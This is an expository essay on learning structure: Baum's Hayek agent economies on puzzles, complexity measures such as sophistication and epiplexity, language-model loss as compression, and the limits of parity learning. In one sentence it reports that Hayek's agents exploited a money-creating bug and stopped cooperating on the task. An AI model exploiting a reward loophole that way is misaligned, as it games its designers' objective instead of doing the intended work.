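| Hayek | Yes | Almost all 100-block problems; almost 90% of 200-block problems in the best run |
| Hayek | No | Problems of about 50 blocks |
| Hayek with a "random choice" instruction | No | 20 blocks consistently, after a week |
| Hayek with auction winners drawn by lot | Yes | Never more than 6 blocks |
| Neural network that evaluates positions | No | 4 blocks |
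| Neural network that evaluates positions | Yes | 8 blocks |
| Genetic programming | In some runs | 70% of 3-block and 30% of 4-block problems |

According to the paper's abstract, Hayek solved "almost all" random problems with 200-block goals, but the 90% figure comes from a single run with three colours and NumCorrect supplied. With 10 or 20 colours, Hayek consistently solved problems of up to 50 blocks. After about a week of training on a 1990s desktop computer, the system solved a new 200-block problem in a few seconds.

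Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs by mutation and recombination, used the same language as Hayek. It did slightly better when its programs no longer had to declare the job finished, solving 80% of four-block problems and 30% of five-block ones. The neural network's results also come from this easier version.

The comparison with the neural network is less fair than it appears in the table. The network's input included only the top five blocks of each stack, so in taller problems it depended on NumCorrect to compare the bottom of stack 1 with the template. It also evaluated one move at a time, while a Hayek agent could make a long series of moves before the result was evaluated.

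Baum and Durdanovic found three types of trained agents. A few "cleaners" removed blocks from stack 1. About a thousand "stackers" shuffled blocks between the other stacks and added some to stack 1. "Closers" declared the job finished. Nearly all the agents bid roughly A × NumCorrect + B, where A and B were close to constant for each agent.

At the start of a problem NumCorrect is low, so a cleaner wins with its higher B and removes the wrong blocks. The stackers then try different sequences of moves, and the one that adds the most correct blocks bids highest. When the copy is complete, any further move would lower NumCorrect, so a closer wins. On a tall stack, hundreds of agents act in turn, each making tens of moves. The method fails when the next block needed lies under five or ten others and no agent has a sequence that reaches it.

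Hayek exploited structure by breaking the task into stages and, at each stage, comparing about a thousand useful sequences of moves instead of every possible sequence.

### What NumCorrect gave away

A count of the correct blocks gives the agents a nearly complete measure of progress. They don't have to discover that the order of the blocks matters, that only an unbroken match from the bottom counts, or that a higher count means a better position. Each correct block confirms part of the solution, as each lamp on the lock does.

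Without NumCorrect, Hayek had to write its own version. It found a loop that counted matching positions but didn't check for empty ones, and with this approximation it could solve problems of about 50 blocks. Correcting the loop required a single large change. Baum and Durdanovic then added an instruction that chooses at random between two pieces of code. An agent could now run the old code half the time and the new code the other half, and a later mutation could keep whichever earned more. With this addition, Hayek consistently found the exact formula for NumCorrect.

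But the formula took hundreds of slow instructions to run, while the supplied function had taken one, so learning was perhaps 100 times slower. After a week, Hayek was consistently solving problems of no more than 20 blocks. Baum and Durdanovic argue that a faster computer would compensate, because progress followed a similar curve. That is plausible, but they didn't run Hayek long enough to find out. Even so, 20 blocks without help is well beyond the eight that the neural network reached with help, and it is the best evidence that Hayek discovered structure for itself.

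### Rubik's cube and Rush Hour

For the cube, Baum and Durdanovic tried several languages, rewards and ways of presenting the problem. In one series of runs, they rewarded Hayek for the number of pieces it had put in place in a fixed order. It learned to place about ten of the 20 movable pieces, enough to complete the first layer and add two pieces of the middle one.

In another run, it solved 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-moves and 40% of those scrambled with 30. It is hard to tell whether this is much better than solving half a cube, because the paper doesn't make clear which model of the cube the run used. In one model, two of the three possible moves turned the whole cube in the hand. If the scrambles included those moves, many of the 20 or 30 moves did not scramble the cube any further.

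Every version improved for a few days and then stopped. As more of the Rubik's Cube is solved, a learner needs longer sequences of moves to place the remaining pieces without disturbing the others, and it gets no reward for a partly correct sequence. The difficulty of finding the next sequence therefore grows exponentially with its length. Rewarding correct pieces also steers a learner away from Thistlethwaite's method, whose first stage produces no visible progress. Baum and Durdanovic doubted that their first language for the cube could express the concept of a piece, as opposed to a coloured square, so they built that concept into a second language.

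Rush Hour is a sliding puzzle in which cars on a six-by-six grid move only forwards and backwards, and the aim is to get one marked car out. Hayek trained on the 40 puzzles sold with the game and on easier versions with some cars removed. Across all runs, it solved 15 of the originals. A typical run solved about five, and the best solved nine. Genetic programming with the same instructions solved none, even when it trained only on the first puzzle.

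In puzzle 20, Hayek's winning bids rose from 6.7 to 13.9 over five auctions, for a final reward of 13. The agents' estimates therefore rose as they neared a solution. They took 106 actions, while random search needed 13,532 moves on average. But the language again included an important idea, an instruction that moved an agent's attention from a car to whichever car was blocking it.

### Five rules for a stack of any height

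The version with a thousand agents could solve problems only up to some finite size. Its successor, Hayek4, learned a program that can solve Blocks World problems of any size. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber report in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that this program has just five rules. Each rule consists of a pattern, an action and a bid.

In their example, one rule applies when stack 1 matches the bottom of the template and the next colour needed is on top of stack 2. It moves that block to stack 1. Another applies when the next colour is somewhere in stack 3, and moves the top block of stack 3 out of the way. A third applies in any position and removes a block from stack 1, but it bids less than the others, so it wins only when they don't apply.

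These five rules fit Baum's idea of an Occam program very well. They are compact, solve an unlimited number of problems, and work by using what the problems have in common. But Hayek4 used a new language, in which a single symbol can stand for any series of blocks and must match the same series wherever it appears. Comparing stack 1 with the template, which took a long loop in the old language, now takes one symbol.

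Kwee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the discovery. When they supplied the five rules by hand, their version of the system built stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 problems. When it had to find the rules itself, it typically got stuck at five blocks. They had changed some details, including the reward, so their failure doesn't refute the original result. But they wrote that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art", whereas Baum and Durdanovic had described its behaviour as largely robust to changes in its settings. Baum and Durdanovic also report that Hayek4 made no breakthrough on Rubik's cube.

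### Sokoban with hand-written concepts

In Sokoban, a worker pushes barrels around a warehouse until each one is in a storage place. The worker can't pull, so a single bad push can make a level impossible. Schaul combined the Hayek economy with modules he wrote by hand for concepts that people use in the game. One pushed a barrel to a chosen place, another got the worker into a closed-off area, and others put the storage places in order or detected some hopeless positions.

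Schaul counted a level as "understood" if the system could solve it repeatedly with few wasted actions. With a basic set of instructions, the system met this standard on one-barrel levels after fewer than 20 auctions on average. The winner was usually a single agent that pushed a random barrel to a random free storage place. With only one barrel, the hand-written module for pushing barrels solved nearly the whole problem.

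Two-barrel levels were harder. In one, the system met Schaul's criterion for understanding in only a quarter of its runs. Schaul looked at the agents and concluded that they were still choosing at random despite meeting it.

With all the modules and some ready-made combinations of them, the system solved the first traditional level, which takes at least 97 pushes. Successful runs needed 165 auctions on average after practice on easier levels, and 273 without it. The most common successful program had only two instructions, to bring barrels to storage and, if that failed, to open up a closed area. But the system never understood this level, and it solved none of the next four within 10,000 auctions.

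This two-instruction program is compact only if the modules it calls are left out of the count. Each instruction calls a substantial piece of code that Schaul had already written, and any fair count of description length would include that code at least once. The modules solved only one level, though their length might have been justified if they had solved hundreds.

The economy also contributed less than it had in Blocks World. Agents mostly worked alone. Schaul attributes this to the reward coming only at the end, since an agent that could solve a level alone had no need to cooperate. He still judged the approach viable and described the thesis, which took under six months, as the first step in a project of at least three years.

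### Planning around obstacles

One of Schaul's modules used an early form of what Baum called Relevance Based Planning. If a barrel blocks the doorway to a room the worker needs to enter, the planner first finds a route as if the barrel could be moved, then looks for a way to move it. If a second barrel prevents the necessary push, that barrel becomes relevant too. The planner never considers barrels elsewhere in the warehouse, which greatly reduces the search.

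Baum designed the method by observing how he solved Sokoban problems himself. In its full form, the planner works through the obstacles in the order they arise. If clearing one obstacle creates a problem later, the planner tries to prevent that problem by inserting an earlier step. If the whole plan fails, it switches to another plan.

The evidence that this works is thin. Schaul's system solved its first traditional level only after he added the planning module, but in the same experiment he also added loops, logical operations, an ordering for the storage places and other instructions. He had not yet written the more powerful version of the module, in which the planner and the test for hopeless positions could call each other. Baum's paper on the method refers to a worked Sokoban example but gives no success rates.

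Baum wanted to use the planner as one of many "scaffolds". His patent application *Method and system for constructing cognitive programs* (Baum, 2006) defines a scaffold as a procedure with slots for other programs, together with guidance on how to build the programs that fill them. For example, a scaffold for estimating how many oranges fit in a room could have one slot for a program that estimates how many fit in a box and another for a program that estimates how many boxes fit in the room, and then multiply the two estimates. An automatic search could look for each program separately, using examples specific to that program.

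Baum proposed a design tool that would turn each finished module into a single instruction for later searches to use, because only small programs are easy to find. He writes that genetic programming experiments seldom test as many as 10^8 candidates. With ten instructions to choose from, that is only enough to try every program of eight instructions. In 2009, Baum reported that he had experimented with this framework only in Sokoban, and the larger system remained a proposal.

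### Compactness, modules or language?

These experiments give little evidence that compactness produced the results. Hayek taxed the number of instructions executed, which rewarded fast programs rather than short ones. The population that solved 200-block problems contained more than a thousand agents with complicated formulas, and the agents for Rush Hour could have up to 20,000 elements each. Hayek4's five rules suggest that a compact program can generalise further, but the change of language could explain the difference equally well.

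The case for dividing a program into modules is stronger. Hayek and genetic programming used the same language for Blocks World, and Hayek solved much larger problems. Baum and Durdanovic also tested Hayek's economic rules by breaking them. When they picked auction winners at random, weighted by bid, Hayek never got past six blocks and made no progress on the cube. When a bug let agents create money, the agents learned to exploit it and stopped cooperating on the problems. When the tax was too high, only random agents remained.

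The lottery experiment is less decisive than it looks because the auction both assigns credit and chooses the best action from all those the agents have tried out. If a thousand agents make similar bids, a lottery picks the best one only about once in a thousand auctions. Hayek would then play badly even if every agent had received the correct credit. A better test would still let the highest bidder act and change only who gets paid. The experiments with created money come closer to this and support Baum's explanation.

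The language mattered at least as much as the economy. The first Hayek needed rewards for partial progress to solve large Blocks World problems, and the second, which used a language like machine code, was ineffective. Adding one random-choice instruction let the third find a formula it had missed. The economy was good at combining pieces that were short in the language, but it stalled whenever the next useful piece was long. The designers therefore decided much of what Hayek could discover when they chose the language.

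### Economies and learned solvers since then

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt Hayek's economy with language models as the agents. All the agents share one model and differ only in their written instructions, bids and wealth. In the best run on a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents limited to short answers improved from 15.9% to 57.0%. The average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the same model scores working alone and without that limit. Changing the rent or the rewards lowered the average to between 39.0% and 41.8%, a much smaller effect than Baum and Durdanovic saw when they broke the rules in their own experiments. The system did better on other tasks, such as answering questions about company accounts, but Qi and colleagues didn't test it on any of Baum's puzzles.

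Learned solvers for those puzzles have mostly succeeded without an economy. In 2019, DeepCubeA, from the University of California, Irvine, solved every scrambled cube in its test set. It trained a neural network on cubes scrambled from the solved position to estimate how many turns remained, and used that estimate to guide a search. It therefore learned its own measure of progress, whereas Hayek had relied on counting correct pieces. Neural Logic Machines, also from 2019, learned a different version of Blocks World from small examples and then solved larger ones. Its designers had built the form of logical rules into the network, so its success also depended partly on the choice of language.

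Pastukhov (2025), in *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks*, trained six levels of decision-makers, each setting subgoals for the one below. The system learned all the subgoals from scratch, without hand-written concepts or examples of play. This is close to what Baum hoped an automatic search would do, although Pastukhov still fixed the number of levels.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, with no planner built in. They partly worked out how it chooses its moves. For each square, certain signals inside the network represent the direction of a planned move, and their strength reflects how good that move is. Several of the network's mechanisms resemble a classic search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal. The network also solves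 more levels when it has more time to compute before moving.

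## Can structure be measured apart from description length?

Baum and Durdanovic could judge how much structure Hayek had found only by the problems it solved. A direct measure of the structure in data would be useful. K(x) is not such a measure, because it is highest for random noise, which has no structure. A novel, for instance, compresses better than random letters of the same length, so its K(x) is lower.

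K(x) is also low for simple rules with rich consequences. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives the example of all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program can produce them by checking every possible text and keeping those that pass. That program describes an enormous part of mathematics, but it would be too slow to help anyone who needed a particular proof.

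### Structure function, sophistication and depth

In 1973, Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate pattern from noise. For a string x, his structure function gives, for each model length, the number of further bits needed to pick out x with the best model of that length.

Grünwald's example is a string of 10,000 digits with four times as many 0s as 1s. Suppose also that a 1,000-bit program determines exactly where the 1s fall. A ten-bit model that records the proportion of 1s reduces the number of bits still needed to specify the string from 10,000 to about 7,220. Each further bit of model then saves only about one bit until the model is long enough to hold the whole program, when the number still needed drops from about 6,200 to zero.

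The two sudden drops mark two useful descriptions of the same string. In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) discuss a 2022 proposal to treat several such drops as a sign of emergence. A gas, for example, has a short description in terms of temperature and pressure and a much longer one that tracks every molecule. Elmoznino and colleagues object that a longer model may just be another explanation of the same data and need not describe how small parts form larger wholes.

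In 1988 Moshe Koppel introduced sophistication, which reduces the structure function to a single number. It is the length of the smallest model that leaves only noise unexplained. In one version, the model is a set S that contains x, and the sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) for which

K(x|S) > log2 |S| − c,

where |S| is the number of strings in the set and c is a small allowance. The condition means that x is a typical member of S, so that picking it out takes nearly as many bits as picking out any other member. Coin tosses have a sophistication close to zero, because the set of all strings of that length is already a good enough model. If chance alone placed the 1s in the lopsided string, its sophistication would be about ten bits.

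Examples of high sophistication are much harder to give. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) explains that highly sophisticated strings exist but that nobody can point to one. Chaitin proved that any system of axioms has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which it cannot prove a lower bound on K(x) for any particular string x. The same limit applies to sophistication, because sophistication can't exceed K(x) by more than a constant. Many objects that look intricate, such as two fluids mixing, may also have short descriptions that take an enormous amount of computation to expand.

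The physicist Charles Bennett proposed counting that computation. In 1988 he defined the logical depth of a string as the number of steps a nearly shortest program needs to print it. A record of coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest program just contains the record and prints it. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, because the only known short description of them is the program that repeats the training.

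Depth measures how much computation it takes to produce a string from a short description, not how much a learner could get out of the string. A program could scramble a seed a trillion times and then print a million digits of the result. If there is no faster way to produce the digits, they are very deep, but they may still look like noise to anyone who studies them.

None of these measures reflects how hard it is to predict the output of an ordinary pseudorandom generator. A short, fast program prints the output from a short seed, so the output's K(x), K^t(x), sophistication and depth are all low, but a learner without the seed can do no better than guess each digit.

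### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity in January 2026 to measure the structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract. They start from Rissanen's two-part code but admit only programs that run within a time limit T. Let X be data from some source, such as a collection of images. A program P qualifies if, within T steps, it can calculate the probability P(x) of any possible data set x and can also generate samples with those probabilities. The best program, P*, minimises

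|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the data that the source might produce. The two parts of this minimum are the two measures:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log2(1/P*(X))].

S_T is the epiplexity, the length of the best model. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the number of bits that still look random once the learner has that model. For 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands on 1 a fifth of the time, S_T is about ten bits plus a constant and H_T is about 7,220 bits. For a fair coin, S_T is a constant and H_T is 10,000 bits.

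Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom digits, like fair coin tosses, have high H_T and almost no S_T. Hardly any truly random string has a much shorter description, so a fast program that often shortened pseudorandom strings would tell the two apart, which no efficient test can do. H_T for a million pseudorandom digits must therefore be close to a million bits. The sum of S_T and H_T can't be much more than a million bits, because a very short program can treat every string as equally likely, so almost nothing is left for S_T.

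This result is an average over all possible seeds. If the data set is one particular pseudorandom string, the best program can contain the seed. H_T is then close to zero, and S_T is the length of the seed and the generator, even though no efficient learner could find that program. The definition limits a program's running time but not the time needed to find it. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) makes the related point that epiplexity is a static quantity, which describes the structure available in principle and not how learning reaches it.

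The proven lower bound on structure is also small. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, some sources of n-bit data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. For a million bits, log2 n is only about 20. The evidence that real data contain far more structure comes from measurements.

### Two ways to estimate it

Nobody can search through all fast programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. Counting the bits in a network's weights would greatly overstate what it has learned, especially if a large network has seen little data, so they instead estimate the length of a description of the training process.

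The simpler method uses the loss curve. As a network trains, its loss is the number of bits it needs to encode each new token, a token being a small unit of data such as a piece of a word. The estimate is the area between this curve and the final loss:

|P| ≈ Σ (log2(1/P_i(Z_i)) − log2(1/P_M(Z_i))),

where Z_i is the i-th piece of training data, P_i is the network just before it sees that piece and P_M is the final network. If the loss falls steadily from 6 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is 2 million bits. Random data give an area near zero because the loss never falls, and very simple data give a small one because it falls at once.

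This method isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result needn't be an upper bound itself, and it doesn't show that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. A badly tuned network can also inflate the area by learning slowly, so the estimate depends on careful tuning.

The more rigorous method uses two networks. A teacher learns from the real data, and a student learns from tokens drawn at random from the teacher's predictions. Anyone with a copy of the student can reconstruct each token from a short message, whose length is roughly the KL divergence, a measure of how far the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. When the two networks agree, that length is close to zero. Together, the messages contain everything needed to build the student, and their total length is the estimate of structure.

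The second method takes two to ten times as long to run. The loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank data sets in a similar order.

### Cellular automata and games in reverse

Finzi and colleagues first tested the measure on elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells, which are either 0 or 1, and a rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained networks to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens for each rule.

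| Rule | Loss during training | H_T | S_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | Made no progress | Highest | Close to zero |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

The three programs that generated the data are almost identical in length and running time, so neither K(x) nor a step count would distinguish them.

In a second experiment, networks were trained on records of the same chess games in two orders, with either the moves or the final board first. The board is straightforward to work out from the moves, but the reverse is much harder. With enough computation, both H_T and S_T were higher for the board-first order. K(x) would barely change, since a short program can swap the order.

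After further training on new tasks, the two networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the board-first network was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. So it had learned something more useful for that task, even though its original training data were harder to predict.

A model can also need more structure than the program that generated its data. In another experiment, a program generated a sequence from a random table of transition probabilities between eight symbols. The network received the sequence and only part of the table. To predict well, it had to use the probabilities it received and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, which the generating program never does. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the network received either all of it or none.

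### Gliders

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. Its rules fit in a few lines, but they produce recognisable objects, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid and collide. An observer with enough time can predict a later state by applying the rules repeatedly. An observer with less time can do better by learning the objects, their speeds and the results of their collisions, which takes a longer program. Finzi and colleagues argue that the Game of Life therefore has higher epiplexity for the more limited observer, but they haven't proved it.

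Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rule 54, which also produces gliders. One network predicted the final state directly, while another wrote out the intermediate states one by one. With little computation, the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose with more training. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step network suddenly gave the shorter total description, and both the description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. They think the step-by-step network had probably learned the simple rule and just applied it repeatedly.

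A predictor that can simulate every step doesn't need to model gliders, just as a solver with unlimited time doesn't need Thistlethwaite's stages. The structure that epiplexity measures therefore depends on the time limit as well as the data.

### Text against images

Pretraining is the general stage of training before a model learns particular tasks. Pretraining on text has proved useful for tasks as different as robot control and theorem proving, while pretraining on images hasn't helped as broadly. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images, training networks with up to 160 million weights on at most 5 billion tokens. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most information in total but the least structure, because more than 99% of their information was random detail, such as exact pixel values.

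They extended the comparison to a trillion tokens and 10^25 arithmetic operations, using published formulas for how loss falls with more data and larger networks. Text again had the highest epiplexity. But encoding the images as learned symbols instead of raw pixels raised their epiplexity considerably, so part of the difference between text and images may come from the encoding.

The ranking fits the success of text, but it covers too few data types to show that epiplexity is the reason. Text also differs from images in other ways; for example, people write it to communicate what they know.

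### Does more structure mean better transfer?

Finzi and colleagues state that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on any particular new task. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, whether or not that structure is relevant to the task. For example, a network could absorb a great deal about chess openings without getting any better at translating French.

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the original paper, tested the link between epiplexity and wider generalisation, which they called "largely untested". They trained a separate language model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven other tasks. With only five data points, the correlation is barely significant (p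 = 0.05).

They then built a system that chooses training data by expected gain in epiplexity. With this system, a model with 1.3 billion weights averaged 43.3% accuracy on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% with an earlier selection method and 42.2% without selection. For a model about a tenth of that size, the difference between the two selection methods was within the margin of error.

Su and colleagues also rewarded a text generator for producing data with high epiplexity. A second model trained on its output improved from 73.9 to 76.7 on a set of language tasks. But a model trained on text from a generator without this reward reached 76.0, so most of the gain didn't depend on epiplexity. The reward did keep the text from becoming repetitive or close to noise. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) also uses epiplexity to identify material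 that is neither too simple nor too hard for a model that generates its own training data.

Critics have built cases in which more structure doesn't help. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, made two artificial data sets. The first had rich repeating patterns in the background, but only 10% of its sequences contained a clue relevant to the later task. The second had weaker patterns and included the clue in 95% of its sequences. The first data set scored higher for learned structure in all three runs, but the second led to better task results in two of them, by 25 and 47 percentage points. In the remaining run, the task results were almost equal.

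This supports the limit Finzi and colleagues had already stated, but it isn't a direct test of epiplexity, because Li's score depends almost entirely on how low the loss gets. A low loss is closer to a low H_T than to a high S_T.

In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) examined a formula that other researchers use as a quick substitute for epiplexity. They proved that two representations of the same images can get identical scores even though one allows perfect classification and the other allows only chance accuracy. The flaw is in the substitute, but anyone who trains models to maximise epiplexity will have to use some approximation, as Su and colleagues acknowledge they did.

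### Structure that appears when parts meet

Elmoznino and colleagues (October 2026) measure a narrower kind of structure. They first separate structure from randomness, much as sophistication does. Among the models m that give x the shortest two-part description, they choose the one with the smallest K(m) and call it m_x. They count its length, K(m_x), as structure and the remaining bits needed to specify x as randomness.

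They then ask how much of the model of a whole is new compared with the models of its parts. If x consists of x_a followed by x_b, the novel compositional structure is

C(x_a, x_b → x) = K(m_x | m_a, m_b),

the length of the shortest program that prints the model of the whole when given the models of the two parts.

They explain this with libraries of computer code. Suppose two programs each contain the same 300-bit block once, and naming a function and calling it each take 20 bits. For one program alone, turning the block into a function would lengthen the description from 300 bits to 340. For both programs together, it shortens the description from 600 bits to 360. The function therefore belongs in the best joint library but not in the best library for either program alone, and C counts the bits needed to describe the function.

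C is close to zero if both programs already use the same library, because the joint library contains nothing new. It is also close to zero if the programs have nothing in common, because the best joint library is then just the two separate libraries side by side. Elmoznino and colleagues repeat the comparison for larger and larger pieces to get a profile of where new structure appears. They expect music to show new structure at many scales, as motifs form phrases and phrases form movements, and a random string to show almost none.

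They tested the definition by searching for objects with a high score. In one experiment, they evolved strings of 128 symbols over 2,000 generations. Some runs rewarded new structure at every scale, and others rewarded only the total length of the model. The models were grammars, lists of rules such as "A stands for 01" and "B stands for AA". Rewarding new structure at every scale produced strings whose grammars had fewer and shorter rules but more levels of rules within rules. Rewarding only total length produced longer, flatter repetitions.

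In a similar experiment with images, the first reward produced repeated shapes and a consistent palette, while the second tended to produce unrelated bands of colour. The networks that drew the images were about the same size under both rewards, but those evolved under the first reused their internal features more.

The experiments show that compositional structure differs from the total amount of structure, but not that it helps anyone learn or solve problems. The string result also follows partly from the experiment's design, since the reward favoured nested grammars and the researchers then measured how nested the grammars were. Elmoznino and colleagues add that the scores depend on how one divides an object into parts, and that they don't yet know how stable the scores are across compression methods.

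The new measure adds a condition about reuse that epiplexity lacks. A collection of unrelated but learnable facts can have high epiplexity, because a model has to absorb all of them, but joining the facts produces little compositional structure. The reuse condition brings the measure closer to Baum's idea of modules that a program uses repeatedly. However, the formal definition of C has no time limit, so it treats a long pseudorandom string as a simple object with a short model, whereas epiplexity, averaged over seeds, treats the string as noise. The practical versions of C avoid this only because their compressors are limited.

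### A repair with something missing

Epiplexity is best seen as a correction to description length. It is still measured in bits, and it comes from Rissanen's two-part sum, with a time limit added and the noise counted separately. Someone who thinks compression is enough for learning could accept it with little change to that view.

However, the repair breaks the link between structure and compactness. Occam's razor still favours a short model of any given dataset, but a dataset with more structure has a longer best model. Su and colleagues conclude that it may be best to train a model on data that make the model as incompressible as possible, in the hope that it can reuse what it learns.

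None of these measures captures how much computation a regularity saves. Thistlethwaite's idea takes few bits to state, so it would add almost nothing to a count of structure, even though it saves a lot of searching. A regularity that takes a million bits to describe might save no time on the cube. Epiplexity includes time only as a limit on the model, and logical depth counts the steps needed to print a string, not the steps saved in solving a problem.

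A measure of how well a learner exploits structure would have to account for the tasks as well as the data. Finzi and colleagues mention a 2025 argument by Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto that past data are useful because they reduce the time needed to solve new tasks. In that argument, the greatest possible speed-up depends on how much information the data and the tasks share.

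## What do trained neural networks show?

Language models are the best evidence for the view that compression is enough for learning. In pretraining, developers train a model only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which amounts to compressing the text. Models that predict text better have generally been better at mathematics, programming and many other tasks.

### Loss as a code length

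A language model's loss is the average number of bits it needs to encode each token, where a token of probability p takes −log2(p) bits. In an example from Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), a model has read "I really like" and the next word is "chocolate". If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of one quarter, the word takes two bits. Greene's *Compression and Intelligence* (2026) explains that arithmetic coding can encode a long text to within a couple of bits of the total for its tokens, so pretraining directly shortens a code that people can use.

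That code length does not include the size of the model. In 2006 Marcus Hutter started a prize for compressing 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, with the size of the decompression program counted in the total. The text was expanded to a billion bytes in 2020, and by late 2024 the best entry had reduced it to about 111 million.

Large language models would do badly under these rules because of their size. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that DeepMind had trained mostly on text. It compressed images to 43% of their original size, compared with 59% for PNG, a format designed for images. It compressed speech to 16%, compared with 30% for FLAC, a format designed for sound. But at two bytes each, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 billion bytes, 140 times as much as the text in Hutter's prize.

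A different way of counting avoids this problem because the weights don't have to be sent. The sender and receiver run the same training program, and the sender encodes each token using the network as it was just before it trained on that token. The total is the length of the training program plus the sum of the losses over training. The part of that sum above the final loss is the simpler estimate of epiplexity. Because pretraining goes through most of the text only once, the sum also measures how well the network predicted text it hadn't yet seen. Compression and generalisation are then nearly the same measurement, so the Occam theorem isn't needed to connect them.

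This makes a language model a good predictor of text, but it doesn't explain why the model should be good at anything else. In 2024 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues tested whether better predictors also do better on benchmarks, using about 30 public models. The fewer bits a model needed per character of fresh text, the higher its average score on 12 benchmarks. The relationship was almost linear, with a correlation of about −0.95.

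### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques in modern AI are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a compressor. He published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on a sample of the company's own code held out of training.

*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) lists losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for an unnamed recent model. These losses use natural logarithms, so a loss of 1 equals 1.44 bits per token, and the three figures convert to roughly 1.43, 1.31 and 1.10 bits. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), OpenAI associates the loss of 0.76 with the start of its groundbreaking results in mathematics.

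Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests the mundane explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and then the results of two years of research arrived together.

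The record is an imperfect measure of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may affect comparisons between older and newer models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, since newer models train on more code. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured 19 open-weight models and found that their losses on web text, code and miscellaneous material correlated strongly.

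Even a perfect measurement of a model's loss would be little help in predicting its abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Ivanov adds that a model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, even though its loss is infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero.

### A rule of 44 bits

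Parity is the standard example of a short rule that neural networks struggle to find. Suppose each input is 100 random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of ten particular bits are 1. The learner has to work out which ten bits matter. There are 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten bits out of 100, so about 44 bits are enough to describe the rule.

Very little data is also enough to determine the rule. Each wrong choice of ten bits gives the right label for exactly half of all inputs, so it fits 51 random examples with probability 2^−51. The chance that at least one wrong choice fits all 51 is below 1%.

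Linear algebra can find the rule quickly from a few more examples. Each of the 100 positions gets an unknown, which is 1 if the position matters and 0 if it doesn't. Each example gives an equation. The unknowns at the positions where the input has a 1 must add up to an odd number if the label is 1, and to an even number if the label is 0. A hundred independent equations determine every unknown, and 110 random examples include that many with probability above 99.9%. Solving them takes about a million steps.

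Gradient descent can't use the examples in this way. It adjusts each weight according to averages over the examples, and the labels affect those averages only through their correlation with some quantity that the network computes. But different parities are uncorrelated with one another on random inputs, so the squares of any one quantity's correlations with all the possible parities add up to at most 1. With 1.7 × 10^13 candidates, the typical correlation is about one in four million, so the gradient is almost the same whichever ten bits matter. Detecting a correlation that small takes roughly 10^13 examples, which is no improvement on testing every candidate.

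Experimental results are consistent with this argument. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on parities of a random subset of the input bits, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing in any reasonable time. In 2022 Boaz Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks do learn parities of a few bits, but the number of training steps grows roughly as it would in a search through every possible subset of that size. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent can in principle imitate any efficient learner, including one that uses linear algebra, but only with a specially constructed starting network and very precise arithmetic.

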